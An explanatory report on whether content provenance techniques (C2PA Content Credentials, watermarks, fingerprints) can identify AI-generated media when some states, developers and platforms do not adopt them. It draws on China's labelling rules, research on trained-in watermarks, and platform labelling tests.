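# Can content provenance standards work when hostile states and some AI developers refuse to adopt them?

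## What signatures, watermarks and fingerprints can show

Content provenance is a record of who or what made a digital file, when, and how people or software changed it afterwards. This record matters more now that AI models produce pictures, voices and video that people struggle to tell from real recordings. The three main techniques are signatures, watermarks and fingerprints. A cryptographic signature protects a written record that travels with the file. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound, which a detector can read. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the content and looks up in a database of known files.

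The leading standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which formed in 2021 to merge an initiative led by Adobe with one led by Microsoft and the BBC. By January 2025 it had more than 200 members, and its steering committee included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Sony, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and the Australian, Canadian and British cyber security agencies. C2PA calls its signed record a Content Credential, whose technical name is a manifest.

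C2PA is voluntary. Its stated goal is "global, opt-in, adoption of digital provenance techniques", and according to the NSA guide, creators and distributors choose whether to include provenance information and how much. A state, AI developer, device maker or platform that does not apply, keep or read the marks is a non-adopter. C2PA therefore has to work under partial adoption, where some producers and platforms use the standard and others do not.

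Suppose that five days before an election, a 40-second video appears online that seems to show a candidate agreeing to take money from a building contractor. The candidate's campaign says it is fake, and reporters are phoning the election authority. An official there has until evening to state what is known about where the video came from, using the file and whatever marks it carries.

### How a Content Credential works

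In the simplest case, someone filmed the meeting on a phone that supports C2PA. When the recording ends, the phone's software writes a set of assertions, which are short statements about the file. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds of assertion and requires two of them in every manifest, one describing actions such as "created", "edited" or "published" and one tying the manifest to the file.

The actions assertion also has a field for the type of source. In its guidance for implementers, C2PA gives the example of a video generated from a text prompt, where the model's software enters a code meaning that a trained algorithm produced the content. A camera enters a different code, so the field distinguishes a capture credential, which states that a camera or recorder captured the content, from a credential that discloses the use of AI.

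To tie the record to the file, the software computes a cryptographic hash, usually with SHA-256, which turns any string of bytes into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit of the input produces a completely different output, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same output. The credential normally sits inside the video file, so the calculation skips the bytes it occupies. The software hashes the remaining bytes, *v*, and stores the result, *h* = H(*v*), in an assertion. For a long video, it can hash the file in chunks and combine the results in a tree, so that a player can check each chunk as it arrives.

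Next the software builds a claim, *c*, which lists the hash of every assertion, and signs it with a private key: *s* = Sign(*key*, *c*). Because one assertion contains *h*, the signature on *c* indirectly covers the whole video. The software can also ask an independent time-stamp authority to attest that the signature existed at a given moment. This would help the official by giving a latest possible date for the file that does not depend on the phone's clock, but it would not show how much earlier the events on screen took place.

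A validator, the software that checks a Content Credential, does this in reverse:

1. It uses the public key in the signer's certificate to check *s* against *c*, then recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the list in *c*. Any edit to the record shows up here.
2. It traces the certificate back to a certificate authority on its trust list, the list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. C2PA maintains one such list, and a validator may let its user add others.
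3. It recomputes the hash of the video and compares it with *h*.

The trust list matters because anyone can generate a key and sign anything with it. C2PA (2026), in version 2.3 of its technical specification, calls a manifest "Valid" when the signature checks out and the certificate was in date and not revoked, and "Trusted" only when the certificate also leads back to an authority on the list. For an election authority, a credential is worth calling valid only if it is "Trusted" and matches its file.

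### Why re-encoding breaks the match

Now suppose the person who filmed the video posts it to a social media platform, which compresses it to save bandwidth. Viewers see the same 40 seconds, but almost every byte is different, so the recomputed hash no longer equals *h* and the third check fails. C2PA deliberately designed the hash to match only one exact file, not versions of it in another resolution or format.

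Checking a file against its credential shows only whether the two match, not how much the file changed. Lowering the resolution produces the same mismatch as replacing a person's mouth. A mismatch does not prove that the file changed, because the validator may have found a credential that belongs to another file. C2PA tells validators to reject the manifest whether the file was changed or the credential belongs to another file.

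A cooperative platform can repair this. It checks the original on arrival, re-encodes it, and signs a new credential that lists the original as an "ingredient" and records the result of the check. Because the original bytes are gone, the viewer cannot repeat that check and has to rely on the platform's signature for that link in the history.

### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential proves who signed the record, and that the signed parts have not changed since. Both halves are narrower than they sound.

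A C2PA signature usually identifies a product. Since version 2.0, the specification has covered the devices, applications and services that sign, and has left the identity of people and organisations to optional extensions. An official checking a file may learn the make of the phone but nothing about who used it.

The signer also does not vouch for everything in "the signed parts". The specification separates assertions the signer makes from those the signing software only gathered, such as text a person typed in, and the signer does not vouch for the gathered ones. The same is true of ordinary metadata outside the credential, such as a GPS position in the standard photo fields, even where the hash protects it from later editing. A place name attached to the candidate video could therefore have been wrong from the start, even if it is protected from tampering.

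C2PA does not verify that content is true. The C2PA explainer describes the technology as "not a cure-all for misinformation", and C2PA makes no judgement on whether the recorded history is true. Its security notes give the example of a photograph of a television screen, which the camera signs correctly and a viewer takes for a real event. Somebody could film a fake of the candidate off a good monitor in the same way, or hire an actor and film in bad light. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of all three techniques, states that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. A dishonest signer, or someone who has stolen an honest signer's key, can attach a false history that passes every check.

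Signatures also cannot prevent stripping, the removal of a credential or watermark by accident or on purpose. C2PA states that its design "does not offer any protection against the complete removal of C2PA manifests", and no signature scheme could do better on its own. A signature lets a checker detect changes to a record that is present, but nothing in a stripped video shows that it ever had a record, so a validator cannot tell it from a video that nobody signed.

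### How watermarks and fingerprints work

A watermark goes into the content itself, so it remains when software discards the metadata. An encoder makes small changes to the pixels or the sound, and a decoder later looks for them.

A watermark too faint to see can still be detected by averaging over many pixels. In a simple textbook scheme, the encoder has a secret pattern *w* that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel, and it adds a faint copy of the pattern to the frame: *x*′ = *x* + *aw*. The decoder multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by that pixel's sign in *w*, then averages the results. This average is close to zero for an unmarked frame and close to *a* for a marked one. In an unmarked frame of one million pixels whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels out of 255, the average strays from zero by about 50/√1,000,000, or 0.05. Changing each pixel by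 one brightness level, which no viewer would notice, shifts the average by about 1, or twenty times as much. Working systems are more complicated, partly because cropping or resizing a frame moves the pixels out of line with the pattern.

A watermark's signal is spread over the whole frame, so moderate compression weakens it without erasing it. This is its main advantage over a hash. But detection is statistical, because the decoder reports a mark when the average passes some threshold, so it can produce false alarms and misses. Some watermarks show only whether a mark is present, while others carry an identifier that a checker can use to find a stored copy of a credential missing from the file.

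The election official may not be allowed to run the watermark detector. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which only a company's own staff can read, from restricted ones, which selected partners such as journalists can also read, and public ones, which have an open detector. A detector finds only the marks it was built to find, so if the official runs the candidate video through one developer's tool, a negative result does not rule out other developers' models.

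A fingerprint is computed from the file and adds nothing to it. One simple version shrinks a video frame to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square lighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, which makes a 64-bit code. Compression and resizing barely alter the code, so software can treat two frames as a match when their codes differ in only a few bits. A cryptographic hash, by contrast, gives unrelated outputs for near-identical inputs.

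A fingerprint check depends on the database it searches. C2PA's guidance gives a scenario in which a man takes a citizen journalist's old video of civil unrest, strips the credential, signs the video as his own and passes it off as recent. A news producer submits a fingerprint to a shared repository, finds the original credential with its earlier date, and rejects the new one. The candidate video might turn out to be a similar case, such as an old interview with a new soundtrack. But a new recording has no earlier copy to match, and neither does a newly generated fake.

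Unrelated images can also produce similar codes, so C2PA recommends that a person look at every fingerprint match before relying on it. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting cannot support the high-confidence results they would show to the public, though they value it for manual forensic work. That seems right for an election authority too, because a match is a good lead for an investigator but a weak basis for an announcement.

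### Certifying recordings and disclosing AI

Policymakers and companies use these tools both to certify that a camera or microphone recorded something and to disclose that AI made something. Disclosure uses an AI mark, which is any machine-readable signal in metadata or a watermark that the content is AI-made. Microsoft's early prototype was built for certification and let viewers confirm that a news video had reached them unaltered from its publisher. Disclosure of AI content was added to the same standard later. California's AI Transparency Act now covers both uses. It requires hidden disclosures in AI output from August 2026, and an option to record provenance on cameras and other recording devices made for sale in the state from January 2028.

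Capture credentials and AI marks fail in different ways when some parties refuse to adopt them, because the people holding the files want different things. A journalist with real footage wants to keep its capture credential attached, so someone faking such footage has to obtain a false credential. Someone passing off AI output as real only has to remove the AI mark or use a model that never adds one.

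If half the world's camera makers ignore C2PA, capture credentials from the other half keep their meaning. Honest people whose cameras cannot sign lose out, because their real footage has no credential to distinguish it from other unmarked content. If one capable AI developer refuses to mark its output, other developers' marks still identify their own content, catch careless users and inform honest ones. But nobody can then treat the absence of an AI mark as evidence that a video is real, and the people with the strongest motive to deceive will choose the model that leaves no mark. AI marks are therefore least useful to the official in cases like the candidate video, which may well be the work of such people.

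### The results a checker can see

When the official has run the checks, the candidate video will fall into one of four groups.

| Result | What the official can state | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid capture credential | A device or application on the trust list signed this file as a recording, and the file has not changed since. | Whether someone staged the scene, filmed it off a screen or cut it to mislead; whether the signer deserved trust. |
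| Valid AI mark | According to the mark, an AI tool made or altered the content. | How much the tool changed, who used it, and whether someone added the mark to real footage to discredit it. |
| Broken credential | The file carries a credential that fails one or more checks. | Whether a platform re-encoded the file, someone edited the content or the record, or the credential belongs to another file. |
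| Nothing | The file has no readable credential or watermark. | Almost everything about its origin. |

Ordinary viewers may not be able to tell the last two apart. C2PA advises software not to display data from a credential that fails validation, and requires a warning if the software shows it anyway. An app that follows the advice may show nothing for a video with a broken credential. The official should therefore run a full validator, which reports the specific failure, on the earliest copy of the file anyone can supply.

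A file in the last row is unmarked content. The official would get that result if a witness filmed the meeting on an older phone, a messaging app dropped the credential in transit, an aide made a screen recording of a signed original, or a foreign intelligence service generated the whole scene with a model that adds no marks.

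## Identifying who refuses to mark content, and how

The candidate video could have reached the election official unmarked because of a choice by the company that trained the model or built the phone, the person who used it, the platform that carried the file, or any government with power over them. The table lists these non-adopters roughly in the order they handle a file, and includes people who run open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Each party can withhold a mark, and most can also supply a false one, which may do more damage because viewers have some reason to believe it.

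| Non-adopter | What it can withhold | What it can fake |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, or a service built on its model | AI marks on everything the service produces, and access to the detector for its watermark | A capture credential on generated video, if it holds a certificate that validators trust |
| Person running an open-weight model | Any AI mark that separate code adds and, with more work, a mark trained into the model | An AI mark on real footage, if the watermark encoder came with the model |
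| Device maker | Capture credentials on everything its cameras and recorders take in | A capture credential on footage no camera took, if it holds a trusted certificate |
| Platform | Credentials, which it can delete on upload, and labels, which it can decline to show | A label of its own, or a false account of the file it received |
| State | Marks on whatever its own agencies make | Any of the above, through companies it owns or can pressure |

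### Developers, device makers and platforms

Developers who mark their output cannot be sure that the mark reaches the user. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 AI image generators and found machine-readable marks in the output of 19 of them, or 38%. Only eight used an invisible watermark, and nine put a visible disclosure on deepfake images. Almost all of the ten services that ran their owners' own models added machine-readable marks, but only about ten of the other 40 did. Many of those 40 used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, and for many of these the check could not find the model developer's watermark.

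The survey predates California's requirement to mark AI output, so a repeat would probably find more marks. But if a developer's detector finds nothing in the candidate video, the official still can't rule out that developer's model, because someone may have used it through a service that dropped the mark.

Device makers have begun to sign what their devices capture. Young and colleagues list recent cameras and phones with C2PA support from Google, Nikon, Leica and Canon. A maker that joins them has to protect the signing software from the device's owner, which is harder on a personal computer than on a current phone. Someone with administrator rights on a computer can replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes the credential, so the owner as well as the maker can fake a capture credential. Android and iOS can detect that an owner has removed the manufacturer's restrictions,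 and can attest that the signing software is running unmodified.

A platform handles content after everyone else, so it can discard the credential when it compresses a video, or keep it but never show it to viewers. Young and colleagues found that platforms that do display provenance take "vastly different approaches". A hostile platform could go further by signing its own re-encoded copy and listing a file it never received as the original.

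### Watermarks in open-weight models

When a company runs a model on its own servers, users can't touch the code that marks the output, but users of an open-weight model have all of that code. The industry usually marks each image with a separate program after the model has made it. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in a Meta paper, *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, that users can bypass such a program "by removing a single line of code".

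Some developers include watermarking even in models that people run on their own machines. Resemble AI's *Chatterbox Multilingual v3* (2026), a downloadable voice model, watermarks all the speech it generates by default. Its MIT licence lets anyone change the code, so someone who knows about the watermark can remove it when cloning a candidate's voice.

The alternative is to train the model to mark its own output, so that the user has no separate marking step to delete. Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, a grid of numbers called a latent, which a decoder then turns into pixels. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, cites Stable Signature as the most representative example of this approach. Stable Signature's developers retrain the decoder until every image it produces contains a fixed string of bits that a separate extractor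 can read. One weakness is that a user can swap in an unmarked decoder, if one exists for the same latents.

Rebuffi and colleagues also worked out how to put the mark in the generator itself, which is harder to replace:

1. They train an embedder, *W*, together with an extractor. The embedder takes a latent *z* and a 64-bit message *m* and produces a marked latent, *z*′ = *z* + ε*W*(*z*, *m*), where ε sets the strength of the mark. They alter and compress the resulting images during training, so the extractor learns to recover *m* after ordinary edits.
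2. They choose one message and use the embedder to mark the latents of the generator's training images.
3. They resume training the generator on these marked latents, for 100,000 steps with one type of model and 10,000 with another. The generator then produces marked latents by itself, and the embedder is no longer needed.

They measure the result by bit accuracy, the share of the 64 bits that the extractor reads correctly, which would be 50% by guessing. When they used the embedder as a separate program on the first type of model, bit accuracy averaged 95.2% over a range of edits, against 97.8% for a comparable watermark in the pixels.

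Fine-tuning, or further training, by the person who downloaded the model is a harder test for a trained-in mark. People fine-tune image models for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model to draw a particular person. Somebody faking the candidate might do it for that reason without thinking about the watermark. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained their marked models further, bit accuracy fell to 70% in one result and 65% in another.

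Those figures are above chance, so some trace of the mark remains, but it would be hard for a detector to use. Suppose the 64 bits the extractor reads from an unmarked image are random, like coin flips. At least 45 (70%) will match the message in about one unmarked image in 1,300, and at least 42 (65%) in about one in 120. To catch a typical image from the retrained models, a detector would therefore have to accept between about 800 and 8,400 false alarms per million unmarked images. A 95% match would occur by chance in only about one unmarked image in 400 trillion. A forensic examiner with dozens of pictures from one account could combine such weak evidence, but a platform that scans millions of uploads could not act on it. These were also fairly small research models, trained on a standard set of labelled photographs, so the results may not carry over exactly to the large models people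 use to make convincing fakes.

Researchers have done similar tests on text models, and their results point the same way:

- *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that the marks tolerate quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, and pruning, which deletes the least useful ones. Both aim to change the model's behaviour as little as possible, so they preserve the mark too. Fine-tuning on general web text did more harm than fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The paper calls durability against such changes an open challenge.
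- *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) dealt with merging, where a user blends the weights of two models. With its new method, a model merged from two fine-tuned copies always had a more detectable mark than the better of the two copies. Merging recovered some of what fine-tuning had taken away.
- *OpenStamp* (2026) tested four trained-in watermarks on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, while fine-tuning it on web text as an attacker might. All four weakened, and the paper's own method weakened least. It also describes a more direct attack, in which the attacker wipes the model's final layer and trains a new one.

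Trained-in marks improved between 2025 and 2026, but no published method in this group keeps its full strength through further training. Better methods would make marks harder to remove, but a determined faker could still pick a model with no mark. From January 2027, California will bar hosting sites from knowingly offering models that do not add durable marks, but nobody can recall the unmarked models that people have already downloaded. Young and colleagues accept that malicious content from open-source models "will not carry these disclosures".

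### How good downloadable models are

This would matter less if open-weight models were obviously worse than closed ones, because viewers would spot the fakes. Arena and Artificial Analysis rank models by showing people pairs of outputs, asking which they prefer, and turning the votes into chess-style Elo ratings. Under the usual formula, a model *d* points behind another is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of their contests, or half if their ratings are equal.

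The text-to-video ratings are from Arena (2026), as of 1 December. The others are from Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, from about August 2026, its *Text to Image Leaderboard*, from about September, and its *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, from the summer. The last column shows the result of the formula.

| Medium | Best open-weight model | Best model overall | Share of votes the open-weight model should win |
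|---|---|---|---|
| Video from text | MiniMax H3: 1,456 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash: 1,541 | 38% |
| Video from a still image, with sound | MiniMax H3: 1,184 | Seedance 2.0: 1,191 | 49% |
| Images from text | Qwen-Image-2.1: 1,035 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst: 1,195 | 28% |
| Speech | Fish Audio S2 Pro: 1,123 | Simba 3.2: 1,229 | 35% |

Video from a still image is the most worrying row for an election authority, because anyone faking a politician can start from a real photograph. On that task the best open-weight model matched the best closed one, within the margin of error. Open-weight models had caught up quickly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* rates MiniMax H3, released in July 2026, at 1,159. The best model on its list from before that summer, released in March, is rated 885. By the same formula, people would prefer H3 to the March model in about five out of six comparisons.

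Open-weight image models lag further behind closed ones. Qwen-Image-2.1, released in September 2026, rates about the same as Seedream 4.0, a closed model from September 2025, so the gap is roughly a year. At the end of November, Qwen-Image-2.1 was still the best open-weight model in the art category of Arena's image ranking.

These rankings measure which output people prefer, not whether a fake would fool them. A person faking secret footage of a payment does not need the most attractive video, because poor light and a shaky phone would suit the story and hide mistakes. The speech ranking also compares each company's stock voices, so it does not show how well a model can imitate a particular politician.

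### China's own marking system

MiniMax and Alibaba, the company behind Qwen, are both Chinese. China does not use C2PA's format, but its law requires marks on AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Labelling Measures with three other agencies on 7 March 2025. The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, which the Standardization Administration of China published as *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the Measures in *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* and the standard in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

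A service must put a visible or audible label on AI content that could confuse or mislead the public, such as cloned voices, swapped faces and realistic scenes. On an image or video, the label is text at an edge or corner that contains "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and a word for "generated" or "synthetic". The text must be at least 5% as tall as the shorter side of the frame, and on a video it must appear at the start for at least two seconds. For audio, the service can use a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

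If a compliant service had made the candidate video in an upright format 1,080 pixels wide, the video would open with a text label at least 54 pixels tall, shown for two seconds. Labels in the middle and at the end are optional, so someone could cut the first two seconds and be left with 38 seconds of video with no visible label.

**Metadata labels.** The duty to label metadata is broader and covers all AI-generated content, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*. The standard puts this label in a field named "AIGC". The field holds a 1 if the content is AI-made, 2 if it may be and 3 if it is only suspected to be, followed by the name or code of the company that made the content and a unique number for the item. The platform that distributes the content adds its own name and number.

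Unlike C2PA, the Chinese standard does not require companies to protect the label against tampering, though it reserves a field for data that would do so. Without that protection, anyone with a metadata editor can delete the label, change the company's name or add a label to real footage, and the required fields will not reveal it. Watermarks are optional too. The only outside document that the standard makes binding is a Chinese character-encoding standard, and a validator that looks only for C2PA manifests would find nothing in a video that complies fully with Chinese law.

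**Platform duties.** Article 6 gives platforms a sequence of checks:

1. If the metadata contains an AI label, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated.
2. If there is no label but the user declares that the content is AI-made, the platform must tell viewers that it may be.
3. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it must tell viewers that it suspects AI.

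In all three cases the platform also records its finding in the metadata as a value of 1, 2 or 3. C2PA has no counterpart to the third step, since it lets platforms ignore files that arrive without a credential. Chinese platforms must look for signs of AI in unmarked content, and the law gives them some responsibility for what non-adopters upload.

Article 10 bans anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, and from supplying tools for doing so. Article 9, however, lets a service provide output without a visible label if the user asks for it, the user agreement sets out the user's responsibilities, and the service keeps logs, including who received the content, for at least six months. This exception covers only visible labels, so the metadata label should remain.

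Article 9 makes sense for a government that mainly wants to trace content. The regulator official Yu Yonghe said the system is meant to make clear what content is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from, according to an article summarised in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The Chinese authorities could find the user behind an unlabelled video by asking the company for its logs. A foreign election authority has no ready way to get those logs, certainly not within five days.

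Compliance is patchy. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a review of roughly the first ten months, found that some services sold watermark-free output as a premium feature. Unlabelled AI videos still circulated on major platforms after several enforcement campaigns, and platforms wrongly flagged some human creators' work as AI. Removal tools were also thriving despite Article 10.

### Who falls outside the Chinese rules

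Services that Chinese companies offer only abroad are probably outside the Measures. Article 2 defines their scope by referring to three earlier regulations. One of these, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, covers services that provide content to the public within China, according to *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright read the 2024 draft similarly in *China's proposed AI labelling regulations*, concluding that it excluded organisations that do not serve the public in mainland China but probably covered foreign companies that target the mainland. The other two regulations might reach further, so the text alone leaves some doubt. Company behaviour fits the narrow reading, since the 2026 review found overseas-facing services that add no watermark by default. A Chinese company may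 therefore label a video for a user in Shanghai and leave the same video unmarked for a user in the country where the election is taking place.

Open-weight models are a separate gap. None of the Measures' 14 articles mentions them, and the standard defines a provider as someone who offers a generation service to the public, including through a programming interface. A person who downloads MiniMax H3 and runs it at home offers no such service. Under the Measures, that person would still have to declare AI content when posting it on a Chinese platform, but not when posting it elsewhere.

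State bodies are harder to classify. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) as applying primarily to the private sector. The text does not exempt state bodies by name, and its ban on removing labels applies to every organisation and individual. A ministry that posts an AI video on a Chinese platform therefore seems to have the same duty to declare it as anyone else. But a military or intelligence unit that runs its own model and publishes abroad is not a service provider, and the agencies that would have to enforce the ban belong to the same government. An election authority in another country therefore cannot rely on the Measures to ensure that covert material from the Chinese state is labelled, although they may help Chinese viewers identify much commercial AI content.

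### Hostile states

Many governments regulate online falsehoods without requiring anyone to mark a file. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, National University of Singapore, 2026) uses a dataset of 409 laws, drafts and policies. Of the 201 countries, territories and other entities in the dataset, 170 had at least one such measure. Criminal penalties for harmful content and official powers to decide what is false were among the most common approaches. Provenance rules are among the types that have grown since 2023.

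Whether Russia or Iran has a labelling law makes little difference to covert material. Such a law would bind companies and citizens, but the state could exempt its intelligence services or not enforce the law against them. Those services could also avoid companies that mark their output by using a downloadable model. An election authority should expect unmarked files from any state that wants to deceive it, whatever that state's laws. State broadcasters are different because they publish under their own names. Election officials can attribute their footage without a credential, but cannot tell from the name whether the broadcaster altered it.

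Governments that support provenance standards do not have to use them either. The NSA and its partner agencies recommended Content Credentials in 2025, but the recommendation did not require other parts of their governments to sign their pictures or disclose edits. Those governments can still publish an altered image without a mark and not break the standard's rules.

A capable state can also attack marks that others have applied. Young and colleagues, writing for Microsoft, expect that nation-state attackers will be able to undermine signatures, watermarks and fingerprints, "even when the algorithms/implementations used are state of the art". They did not test this forecast against a real intelligence service. But the admission is more credible because Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in presenting the techniques favorably.

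The forecast is in a footnote to a passage on using watermarks and fingerprints to recover a stripped credential. There, the study limits the value of recovery in incident response to cases with "unsophisticated adversaries/hobbyists". An attacker can also undermine a technique without breaking its mathematics, by stripping a credential, blurring a watermark or changing a picture enough to shift its fingerprint. Forging a signature is harder, though a state is better placed than most to steal a key, compromise a device or find a cooperative signer. If the official has reason to suspect a foreign intelligence service, even a valid capture credential on the candidate video would need support from other evidence, such as accounts from people at the meeting.

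## Testing whether marks survive posting on social media

The candidate video could have lost its marks even if nobody tried to remove them. Social media platforms process every uploaded file, which can delete a credential that a phone or an AI tool wrote correctly. Platforms publish little about how often this happens, so outsiders have to post marked files and check whether the marks are still there.

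### A test that anyone can repeat

The test takes about a day and uses free tools:

1. Generate images and videos with several AI tools, and list the marks in each file. A metadata viewer shows the ordinary fields, and a public C2PA validator reads Content Credentials. Google's Gemini checks for SynthID, Google's watermark, and OpenAI has a public checker for its own images.
2. Post every file publicly from a new account, using the default settings.
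3. After 24 hours, look for an AI label on each post. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, so open that too.
4. Download each post and repeat the checks from step 1 on the copy.

Researchers at Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen ran this test on 21 September 2026 (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop*). They asked ten AI tools for a very realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Two tools could not supply a video and one could not supply an image, which left 17 files. Fifteen of these had a machine-readable mark that the free detection tools could find. The other two, from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

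The researchers posted all 17 files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos on YouTube, for a total of 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 of them (61%).

| Platform | How it says it detects AI content | Uploads labelled | Files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Signals from Meta's own tools; industry-standard AI signals | 14 of 17 (82%) | Both Kling files; Luma's video |
| TikTok | Its own AI effects; C2PA metadata | 10 of 17 (59%) | Both OpenAI files; both Luma files; the Adobe, Kling and Runway images |
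| X | Does not say | 7 of 17 (41%) | Everything from Adobe, CapCut, HappyHorse, Kling, Luma and Meta |
| YouTube | Its own AI tools; C2PA metadata; an internal detection system | 5 of 8 (63%) | The Grok, Kling and OpenAI videos |

The 15 marked files accounted for 52 of the uploads, and the platforms labelled 34 of those (65%). They missed about a third, even though anyone could have read the marks on this AI content with a free tool. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it labelled neither OpenAI file, although a public validator could read the Content Credentials in both.

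Platforms can also catch files without a readable mark. Instagram labelled Luma's image and YouTube labelled Luma's video. YouTube announced its internal detection system in May 2026 and lets creators remove labels that come from it, but not labels that come from a more reliable signal.

The test was limited to one prompt, one account on each platform and one day of uploads. Every file was AI-made, so the results show how often platforms miss AI content but not how often they label real footage as AI. They also don't directly show what happens to a capture credential.

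### Files from Chinese tools

CapCut, TikTok's sister editing app, adds Content Credentials to its AI output. Platforms labelled five of seven CapCut uploads, and both unlabelled uploads were on X. HappyHorse and Kling instead use the "AIGC" metadata field from the Chinese standard. The C2PA validator returned an error for all their files.

Three of the four platforms labelled HappyHorse's video, but only one of Kling's seven uploads got a label, a video on TikTok. If Instagram and YouTube had been reading the Chinese field, they should have labelled Kling's video too. They probably recognised HappyHorse's video some other way, perhaps from its visible watermark or from the picture itself. Even if a Chinese service labels its output as Chinese law requires, viewers on Instagram may therefore see no label.

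### What is left in a downloaded copy

People often save a video from one platform and post it on another, so the second platform can read only the marks that survived the first. Rijsbosch and colleagues could download videos from Instagram, images from X and everything from TikTok, and they retrieved the YouTube videos through the creator's account. Most of the original marks were gone.

The exceptions were the marks that Google's and OpenAI's detectors read. SynthID is a watermark, so it can survive re-encoding, but only four of the 17 files had it: both Gemini files, OpenAI's image and Runway's image. The other 11 marked files had only metadata, which the platforms mostly discarded.

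TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the copies people download, both in ordinary metadata and as a Content Credential. YouTube did so in some files. If someone downloads a labelled video from TikTok and posts it elsewhere, the file carries a label that the next platform could read.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested one video from OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms. All eight removed its Content Credential, and only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description that did not mention AI. At that time, the public could not use OpenAI's or Google's detector. OpenAI has since added SynthID to its images and opened a preview of its checker to the public, so an election official can now run a downloaded image through both companies' tools.

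### Deepfakes already in circulation

An upload test uses fresh files with intact marks, but real deepfakes may come from tools that add no mark, or may already have passed through several apps. To see how platforms label such deepfakes, Rijsbosch and colleagues used new accounts to collect 10,722 public posts from the same four platforms at the end of August 2026. They searched for 20 keywords. Fifteen, such as "war", "politician", "migrants" and "trump", related to risks that EU law asks platforms to reduce, and five, such as "deepfake", related to AI.

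They then drew a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. Of the 500, 400 came from the risk keywords and 100 from the AI keywords. Three of the researchers judged the posts against the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines on deepfakes, from the viewpoint of someone with little digital experience who watches once at normal speed. All three judged the first 50 posts, and two of them judged each of the rest. They agreed on whether a post was a deepfake about 85% of the time, and settled disagreements by discussion.

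The 400 risk-keyword posts included 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had an AI label applied by the creator or the platform. Across the whole sample, the deepfakes with a view count had a median of 160,000 views. Labels were much more common on posts found through the AI keywords, perhaps because people who write "deepfake" in a caption are more willing to label the post.

With only 43 cases, the true rate could be from about 20% to 48% because of sampling error alone. The keywords and the accounts' recommendations also shaped the sample, so the result does not describe a whole platform. The researchers could not include posts that platforms had already removed. They also counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had marked as unclear or as showing no signs of AI carried an AI label.

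The two rates, 61% and 33%, measure different things. The gap is roughly what one would expect if many real deepfakes lose their marks before reaching a platform, but the study can't show this because nobody knows which tools made the 43 videos and images or where they had been before. The 33% rate is more relevant to the election official. If the candidate video is a deepfake, a missing label would be normal.

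### How much platforms improved during 2026

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has run similar upload tests twice. In October 2025, it posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). In March 2026, it posted more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 (14%). Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

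The March results also show that marks can go unread even when everyone involved says they support them. IPTC, the standards body for news organisations' photo metadata, compared which platforms had recognised which files. OpenAI and Google wrote "made by AI" inside a C2PA manifest, while Meta wrote the same code in the ordinary photo metadata. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only the manifests. Pinterest read both but could not handle Google's more complex manifests. IPTC recommends that AI tools write the code in both places.

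Instagram seems to have fixed much of this by September. Rijsbosch and colleagues posted five files there from the three companies that Indicator had tested, and Instagram labelled all five. If it still labelled only one file in seven, it would almost never label all five by chance. Instagram also labelled both Grok files, which had C2PA metadata but no SynthID, so it has probably started to read Content Credentials.

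The overall rates from the two tests should not be compared, however. Indicator tested LinkedIn and Pinterest, which did best, and left out X, which did worst in September. Rijsbosch and colleagues used tools from seven more companies, and some of those tools produce marks that Western platforms may not look for. Indicator's results also depended on the upload device, which the September test did not vary.

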